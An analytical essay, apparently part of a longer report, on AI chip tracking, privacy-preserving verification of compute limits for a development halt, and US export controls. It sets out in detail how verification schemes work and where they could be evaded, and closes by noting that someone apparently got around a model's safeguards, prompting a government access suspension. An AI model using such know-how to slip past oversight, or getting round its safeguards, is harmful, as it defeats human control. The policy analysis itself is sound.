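Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports the act and cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Some of the tools a halt would need may exist soon, but Congress is building them to help the United States compete.

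In June, Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House, offered a revised text for the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a statement from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, or a timed signal. The department could set different requirements for different countries and buyers, and could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

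The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a company in Nairobi might have to account for its chips to the US government while a company in Texas would not. An enforced halt would at least treat the two companies alike. The act is meant to detect chips diverted to countries under an American arms embargo, and the commerce secretary could add any other country to the list. The Commerce Department would have to consider how to apply its rules where local law protects data or requires it to stay in the country, but foreign governments would have no vote.

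Critics have worried most about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The original Senate bill would have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that this could lead to a mandatory kill switch. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, exaggerated when it reported that the bill already included provisions for one, since the bill only required officials to study the idea.

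The June text no longer calls for that study. It adds that nothing in the act may be construed to direct the commerce secretary to require anything that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But not directing the secretary to require them is weaker than forbidding the secretary to do so. The same text lets the secretary later require "enhanced" mechanisms, after examining any method considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and it does not change the department's other enforcement powers. A court might well decide that the clause rules out kill switches. Congress could settle this by stating that the secretary may not require them.

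CGTN and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law both compare the act with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Clipper encrypted voice and data but gave law enforcement a built-in way to decrypt them. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access system. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and the government dropped the plan.

The Action Fund answers that Clipper exposed the content of private communications, whereas a timed signal shows only where a chip is. It adds that Clipper required new hardware, while location checks need only a software update that the chip's owner controls. This addresses privacy well but security less completely. If every exported chip runs the same tracking software, hackers need to study only one system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that a flaw in the mechanism could expose the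 locations of chips in military systems, or even let an attacker disable them. If the department accepted audits instead, buyers could avoid this risk by giving auditors access.

The Action Fund also says companies would keep the location data and tell the government only if they found evidence of smuggling or tampering. But the June text allows the commerce secretary to keep a record of covered chips, including the location and current end user of each one, and to require anyone involved in making, selling or guarding exported chips to supply the information. Foreign users would have to trust American officials as well as the company that sold them the chips.

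This record is optional, as it was in the version the committee passed. Rehman, who campaigns for a pause, wants it to be compulsory because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". Reusing an anti-smuggling record this way would be the kind of function creep civil libertarians predict, though a fairly mild case, since both uses concern the same chips and companies. A government outside the treaty might find it more worrying, because the record would also show which of its laboratories to cut off.

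Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

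On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are at their authorized locations (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). This makes it difficult to argue that tracking cannot work. The commercial objection remains, since foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips may turn to suppliers such as Huawei. In July, Beijing denounced the act and two related bills (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

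The three bills now seem likely to pass together. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders agreed to include them in the defense bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so the clauses on kill switches and records could change.

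### From sixteen chips to one

Data-center chips are a fairly narrow target, but a halt might have to track more than those. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is safe only as long as 16 H100s cannot train a dangerous model. If training keeps getting about three times more efficient each year, that limit would have to fall by about two-thirds each year to provide the same protection.

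After *t* years, the limit would be 16 ÷ 3^*t* chips, so it would fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years.

| Years of progress | Limit, in H100s | Roughly equivalent machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | Two servers with eight H100s each |
| 1 | 5.3 | Part of one such server |
| 2.5 | 1 | One data-center chip |
| 4 | 0.2 | A top gaming graphics card |
| 6.7 | 0.01 | A good laptop |

The comparison overstates what home machines can do, because it counts only arithmetic. A gaming card typically has 32 gigabytes of memory or less, against about 1,300 for 16 H100s, so it may be unable to hold a model that it is fast enough to train. On the other hand, the table assumes that home machines get no faster.

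The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. The limit would reach one chip in four years if the requirement halved each year, or in a little over a year if it fell tenfold each year. Progress is also uneven. Another invention as important as the transformer would immediately cut the limit from 16 chips to about two. Scher and colleagues worry especially about methods that make much better use of inference or of further training on existing models, because governments might get little warning of them.

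A halt could also slow algorithmic progress. One commenter on Plan A guessed that roughly 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of compute. If a halt stopped that share, the 16-chip limit would take about 25 years to shrink to one chip. This is only an illustration based on a guess, but it shows that the timeline depends heavily on how much progress needs large amounts of compute, which researchers could study now. If the guess is about right, a halt could last for decades without restricting home computers or publication.

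### Researchers or home computers

If the computing power needed for training keeps falling at its historical rate, governments that want to keep a halt effective must either restrict the research that reduces it or monitor smaller and smaller machines.

Scher and colleagues prefer to restrict research, but acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

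The number of people under observation could also grow. Scher and colleagues fear that methods other than deep learning, the approach behind today's models, might need far less computation. Limits on chips would not stop work on those methods, so the group would consider extending the research restrictions to any alternative that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments might then have to watch mathematicians or neuroscientists who had never trained a large model.

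Monitoring home computers would require much more intrusive methods than monitoring data centers. Electricity records would be nearly useless for finding them, since a powerful gaming card draws less power than many space heaters. American courts also protect homes more strongly than businesses. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had conducted a search, and had needed a warrant, when they used a thermal camera to detect heat from marijuana-growing lamps inside a house. In 2018, an appeals court held that a city in Illinois was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed it because the city was trying to improve its grid, not looking for crimes. Agents searching the same readings for forbidden AI training could not offer that justification.

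Governments could instead control consumer chips at the factory, without collecting information about their owners. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the following year miners had found ways around the limits on others. A restriction on AI training would have to resist more determined opponents, and it would limit what people could do with machines they had bought.

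The Huizenga amendment excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, and it requires the commerce secretary to keep the definition that narrow. This protects ordinary buyers, but Congress can change it. American export rules already restricted sales of a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, to China in October 2023.

Plan A relies partly on the large amount of computing a frontier model needs, because it would publish research and so cannot rely on slowing the spread of better methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that training a frontier model on home equipment would take 5 to 10% of the world's consumer devices. If there were 5 billion such devices, a secret project would need 250 to 500 million of them. Their owners would probably notice, and the devices would combine their work very slowly over home internet connections.

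That protection would weaken during the pause, because the frontier would stand still while training methods improved. A threefold annual improvement compounds to a factor of about 240 over five years, which would reduce the number of devices required to between 1 and 2 million. Criminals have already taken over networks of more than a million computers. Slow connections might still prevent such a network from training anything useful, but the number of devices required would no longer be enough on its own to protect the plan.

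Governments following Plan A would then face much the same choice as MIRI, unless they ended the pause. One of the plan's authors has not ruled out limits on sharing new techniques. The plan's openness about research makes it more attractive to civil libertarians than MIRI's draft, but that openness may therefore be easier to promise for five years than for twenty.

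## Whether verification can protect privacy

Inspectors enforcing a halt would need to know what AI chips are doing. Engineers are trying to build systems that would let a data center prove it was obeying a limit without revealing a company's training methods or its customers' conversations. As Lawfare describes the principle, one country runs an agreed program on its private data and shows its rival only the result, in a form the rival can check.

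### A check that ends in pass or fail

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI published as a working draft in June 2026, describes one such check from start to finish. The check relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing one letter of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. A company that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to the contents of a file without showing them to anyone.

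1. Devices on the network cables copy whatever enters or leaves a group of AI servers and calculate hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The company calculates the same hashes itself, so it can confirm that nothing else got out.
2. The company keeps the original data, along with a log of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The company feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own building, which recalculate the hashes. If the data is missing or the hashes differ, the company has failed.
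5. The sealed computers run the job again with the model and settings the company declared. They compare the new answer with the recorded one and test the job against the agreement's rules.
6. The result goes to both sides. If everything is in order, it need only list the hashes that passed. If not, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

Rival governments have no good way to prove that a chip contains no hidden functions, so the design uses at least three sets of sealed computers from different suppliers instead of relying on a computer that both sides trust. The company trusts one set, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts a third. No result leaves the room unless they agree.

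The draft's example is a customer's request to a finished model. Checking a training run would be harder, because the chips exchange far more data. The devices would have to handle much faster connections or be placed around the whole cluster.

### How many samples inspectors need

Random sampling makes this practical. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its records. The chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a large data center needs no more checks than a small one.

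The table applies the formula to a data center with 100,000 H100s, assuming that a project using 1% of the chips also accounts for 1% of the records.

| Share of work falsely reported | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Chance that 3,200 checks catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 days | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4 months | 96% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3 years | 27% |

A small project needs a long time to do anything dangerous, so the last row is less worrying than it looks. Such a project would take three years to pass MIRI's training limit. If inspectors made 3,200 checks every month during that time, the chance that every check would miss it would be less than 1 in 100,000. Even if each check recognized a false record only half the time, the project would have about a 1 in 400 chance of escaping detection.

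Sampling also protects users. If a service handled 100 million requests a day, 3,200 checks a month would cover about one request in a million, and a sealed machine rather than a person would read the sampled requests.

Technical faults are a bigger difficulty. If hardware errors kept one honest record in 10,000 from reproducing, an honest data center would have a 27% chance of failing at least one check each month, the same as one that misreported 0.01% of its work. According to MIRI's draft, the two sides must agree beforehand how to investigate such failures, with more disclosure at each stage. Users' privacy would then depend partly on how often hardware errors occurred.

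Sampling also cannot cover a data center that inspectors don't know about. When a reader raised this in the LessWrong discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the reply was that hidden data centers were a very important problem, but more political than technological.

### The main methods and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

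| Method | What inspectors receive | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A signed statement of what ran | On sale, but doubtful against a hostile government |
| Network devices and re-running | Hashes and a verdict | Pilots on a few racks of servers |
| Power sensors | Electrical readings | Laboratory trial on one chip |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | A signed statement, or a chip that refuses forbidden work | Early design |
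| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof | Demonstrated on smaller models |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Whatever people disclose or spies collect | Available now |

The main security feature in chips is confidential computing, which runs an agreed program in an isolated part of the chip and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Nvidia offers the feature on its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI vendors studied makes it available through its customer interface. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Design flaws in a chip are usually permanent, and Baker's team estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

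Separate devices avoid that expense because engineers can add them to existing data centers. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months, though nobody had built one when they wrote. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which is more reassuring than a company testing its own product.

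Power sensors would reveal the least about users. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a sensor and the same rate held, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate, and a trial on a single chip cannot show whether the method would work across a large data center.

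*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could hide. Re-running the declared work as well makes the limit much tighter. This makes privacy harder to protect, because re-running the work requires users' data, while power readings reveal almost nothing about them.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could record what the chip did or stop it from doing forbidden work, and governments could load new rules later without replacing the processor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Ansari says FlexHEGs still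 need research and notes that their designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing its data or the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that existing systems work for models of up to about 13 billion parameters and can prove only one step or one answer at a time. By an earlier estimate, proving a full run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

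Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove randomly chosen parts of a run instead. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. They have not measured the whole system. Their first version would also exclude mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

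Verification methods that rely on people need no new technology, and they protect users' data mostly by exposing employees instead. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large violation would require many people to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs and interviews with a narrow, agreed set of questions. They say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather information without a country's cooperation, and their methods do not limit them to learning whether it has complied.

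### What an early halt would mean for privacy

Experts disagree about how soon the technical methods could be ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports estimates for verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed a statement saying that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately, according to Fortune (2026).

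Scher and Thiergart think governments can start without the missing technology, because greater access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could visit a data center, count the chips and watch how the operator uses them. This makes an early agreement more feasible but worse for privacy, since inspectors would have the most access before anyone had built the equipment to limit what they saw. Governments might be reluctant to give up that access once the equipment arrived. Shutting the data centers down would avoid the problem, but people would lose the services that run in them.

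The privacy methods also suit a higher computing limit than MIRI's. Baker and colleagues deal only with operations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Two thousand H100s at full speed would perform about 10^25 operations in two months. That is ten times the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement and a thousand times the level at which developers would need approval. To enforce MIRI's limits, governments would need to use more precise methods or let inspectors see more.

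### Whose privacy the design protects

In MIRI's design, inspectors keep only hashes, but the company has to keep the original data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as inspectors might ask for it. For a chatbot, that data is every user's questions and the chatbot's answers. The design therefore conflicts with zero data retention and would create an archive that courts and police could demand.

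A short retention period would reduce the danger. If inspectors drew their samples every day, the company could perhaps delete everything after a week. But inspectors could then no longer recheck old records with better software, which the draft describes as an advantage because a cheat cannot know what future software will detect.

MIRI's draft assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive a foreign inspector, who is in turn trying to steal their secrets. Every safeguard protects one of those sides from the other, and none is designed to protect a user whose own government wants to read the archive.

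This makes some of the privacy protection quite durable and some of it fragile. Washington would always want to keep American model parameters from Chinese inspectors, so it would insist on the sealed computers for as long as the agreement lasted, but no one would defend users' privacy in the same way. The LessWrong reviewer raised this objection to Plan A's privacy rules, and better cryptography would not resolve it.

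### Who writes the rules

Enforcing a ban on training might require the sealed computers to establish only which model ran and whether it was being trained or answering questions. They would not have to judge what anyone wrote. But enforcing a blacklist of uses would require software to read the sampled conversations and infer what the users meant. MIRI's draft suggests that such a blacklist could include fraud and covert influence campaigns.

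A pass or fail result limits how much information gets out, but a single answer can still be very sensitive. A police force, for example, would learn a lot from a yes or no on whether anyone in the sample had discussed Friday's strike. The design guards against this by requiring both sides to agree on the tests and run them on their own machines, but that works only if one side objects to such a question. For users, a narrow rule in the treaty would probably matter more than the choice between sealed computers and zero-knowledge proofs.

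Research on verification has mostly left such questions to others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, considers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty problems. Baker and colleagues do not discuss which organizations should do the checking. This division of labor is reasonable, but a finding that verification is feasible does not show that it would be legitimate.

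### Who holds the keys

Hardware that signs statements or blocks forbidden work depends on cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that let a chip prove its identity or let an authority approve its software. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns keys into each chip and publishes certificates that confirm its identity. The manufacturer also usually decides which basic software the chip will accept. Nvidia, an American company that must obey American law, holds both powers over an Nvidia chip in São Paulo. Baker and colleagues say a chosen inspector might be able to approve the software instead, but then everyone would have to trust the inspector.

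Governments could instead hold the keys jointly, so that a large training run could start, or a new rule take effect, only after several had signed. Ansari rates this as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled which governments would sign or what would happen if one did not reply.

The system's details would determine who had power over whom. Suppose five governments held keys and any three could change the rules. No single government could misuse the system, but three could impose a rule on the other two. If all five had to sign, any one could block an abusive change, but also an urgent security repair.

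It also matters whether chips stop or keep running by default. If a chip needs a fresh license every month, a government can shut down another country's data centers, including those that serve hospitals, by withholding its signature. If chips keep running until the governments agree to stop them, any one government can protect a violator by refusing. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which inspectors can see every license but cannot refuse one. That would leave enforcement to diplomacy and sanctions, which many governments would probably prefer. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a country's reactors remotely either.

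### Keeping the access and dropping the safeguards

Baker and colleagues say plainly that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. They call for guardrails against abuse:

- technology that keeps the work confidential
- a scope limited to large-scale computing
- thorough vetting of monitoring devices
- approval by several parties before any enforcement action

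Most of these are promises that a later government could withdraw. It could lower the threshold by statute, for instance, or make companies keep records for longer.

Physical safeguards are harder to reverse quietly. MIRI's draft calls for network devices that nobody can reprogram, so a government that wanted them to copy conversations would have to replace them. Foreign inspectors would probably notice the replacement, but they might not care if the copying affected only that government's own citizens.

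The network taps in MIRI's draft have a close precedent. A 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. The draft cites devices that serve this purpose at about a hundred American service providers as evidence that the technology for its taps already exists. Access built for one government can become useful to another without any change in the law. In 2024, American agencies announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

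Governments can already demand stored conversations from domestic companies. Verification would add to that power mainly by ensuring that the records existed and that every large provider kept them in the same form. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring early deletion and forbidding use of the records for anything but verification, and domestic law could let users sue if officials broke those rules.

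MIRI's design also includes a place for a third party among the sealed computers. Governments could give that place to a data-protection authority or a court-appointed auditor instead of another state. Someone whose job was to protect users would then see each new test before it ran and could block the release of its result.

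## Whether chip export controls have entrenched US control of computing power

The United States has restricted who may buy the best AI chips since 2022, and critics of a halt treat these export controls as a preview of how a government might use that power. They argue that the controls protect an American lead more than anyone's safety, and that they keep other countries from acquiring their own computing power. Official texts largely support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, partly because the broadest American rule never took effect.

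### The lead over China

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia responded with a chip the rule did not cover, the H800, which was an H100 with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s.

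BIS closed that gap in October 2023, saying it wanted to restrict Beijing's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The new rules also covered Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this in May 2026.

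The 2023 rules added license requirements for several dozen other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. But Nvidia could still sell H100s to a local company in Kenya, Nigeria or Brazil without a US license.

### What the Diffusion Framework would have allowed

That would have changed under the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published a week before Biden left office. In the agency's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the framework would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

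The Framework divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, and none of those allies was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. These included China and Russia, but also Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, neither of which was suspected of trying to build superintelligence. More than a hundred other countries would have had quotas.

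BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The table converts the main limits for a middle-tier country into H100s.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | 1,700 |
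| Ordinary licensed purchases by the whole country | 790 million TPP through 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government signed a security agreement with Washington | Twice as much | 100,000 |
| A company that BIS approved as a "national" user | A separate allocation over about two years | 320,000 |
| An American or allied company that BIS approved as a "universal" user | 7% of the company's chips in any one such country | 70,000, if it owned a million |

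Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. Running together at full speed, they would pass MIRI's training limit in less than six hours and reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Most African governments could not have afforded to fill the quota. By early 2025, India's government had arranged access to about 18,700 AI chips for its national program, which would also have been within the quota. But the Indian conglomerate Reliance was planning a data center of at least a gigawatt, enough to power some 700,000 H100s.

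The quota would therefore have mattered most to middle-income countries with large ambitions. It would also have become less generous over time. Elon Musk's xAI already had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in 2024, twice what an ordinary middle-tier country could have licensed by the end of 2027. BIS had not set quotas for later years.

Small buyers would have had little reason to object. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* confirms that the small-order limit applied to each buyer separately, and these orders did not count against the national quota. Thirty universities and companies could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year. This fits Sastry and colleagues' recommendation to govern only industrial-scale computing.

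The rules for large buyers favored American companies much more clearly. Only companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could become universal users. An American company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in Brazil, more than all ordinary Brazilian buyers together could have licensed. The company also had to keep at least half its chips in the United States and three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. A Brazilian company could apply to become a national user, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists requirements including security checks on its ownership, staff and suppliers, and FedRAMP High, a demanding American government standard for cloud security.

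The Framework also covered models. Companies would have needed US permission to send the parameters of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to many countries. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule extended to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a laboratory in São Paulo might have needed US permission to export its own model.

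Middle-tier governments in Europe were among the first to object. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission protested the same day, saying that European buyers posed no security risk to the United States. Poland's digital minister publicly opposed his country's placement. Gulf states wanted far more chips than the quota allowed and negotiated directly with the incoming Trump administration.

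On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the Framework. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Countries with money and influence now bargained for chips instead of relying on the formula. Poorer countries could no longer point to a published quota, though in most cases they no longer needed a license either.

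The May announcement came with a warning about Chinese chips, the main alternative to American ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS told companies they risked violating American law if they used certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, and could face penalties including prison. A government in Africa or Latin America could reasonably have concluded that Washington wanted a say in its purchases from China as well.

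### Selling chips to China

Washington meanwhile loosened its controls on China, its main rival. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling weaker AI chips to China. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but has more memory. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the 25% charge as a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but BIS requires these chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan can be charged a tariff when they arrive as imports.

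Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and a chip's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

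The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users connected to China, Russia, Venezuela and several other places. This applies the know-your-customer idea behind the 2024 cloud proposal to the clients of a data center in China.

BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that the buyer's country does not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". BIS is thus limiting China's power relative to America's, without claiming that any particular amount of compute is safe. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, ten times the ordinary quota the Framework would have given Brazil. Yet BIS still presumes that it will refuse an H200 to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, even if the same company could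 get one approved for use in China. It is hard to see why the chip would be more dangerous in Malaysia.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund American research. That may be right, but it is an argument about American advantage. The 25% charge on the sales does not make the chips less useful to an army, and someone who believed that more compute in China brought everyone closer to extinction would have no reason to accept the money.

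The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues these rules, states that national security requires the United States to maintain its technological leadership. Critics who say the controls serve American power are therefore close to repeating official policy. Their complaint is stronger when officials justify the same controls to other countries as protection for everyone.

Congress may soon remove some of the president's discretion. Three chip bills are headed for the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. The MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. None of the three bills would limit what American companies may train.

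### Pax Silica and the rule on rented chips

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power among partner countries. Israel and Singapore joined at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Framework had placed all five in the middle tier, so the coalition is more open than the old list of allies, but its declaration does not give members a right to buy chips.

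A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cites the risk of diversion to China. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement excludes purchases by qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents, provided the seller reports them. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore need a US license to install chips in São Paulo that Amazon could install there without one.

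This rule is the best evidence that the controls now entrench American companies, because it is in force and treats two buyers in the same city differently based on nationality. BIS could answer that it has more legal power over an American owner and can more easily punish one if the chips disappear. That is a real security reason, but it would justify favoring American companies in almost any country.

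The same rule covers chips that companies rent out. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS has not completely abandoned that view, but a company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips now needs a license if it knows they will go into a data center serving Chinese companies above the limit of roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centers count as one for this purpose, even if they are in different places.

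The rule also applies to chips that operators already own. A Thai company that was providing this much computing power to a Chinese customer before November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Without one, it risks losing future access to American chips, even if it broke no American rule when it bought the chips it has.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) applies the term "super intelligence" to advanced chips and servers that companies already use. The announcement promotes the worldwide adoption of American technology and does not mention stopping anyone from building a dangerous system. It states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS issued it.

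### Cutting off access to Anthropic's models

A government can cut off access to a model overnight, whereas chip controls take time to affect a country that already has chips. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not give details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the weakness minor.

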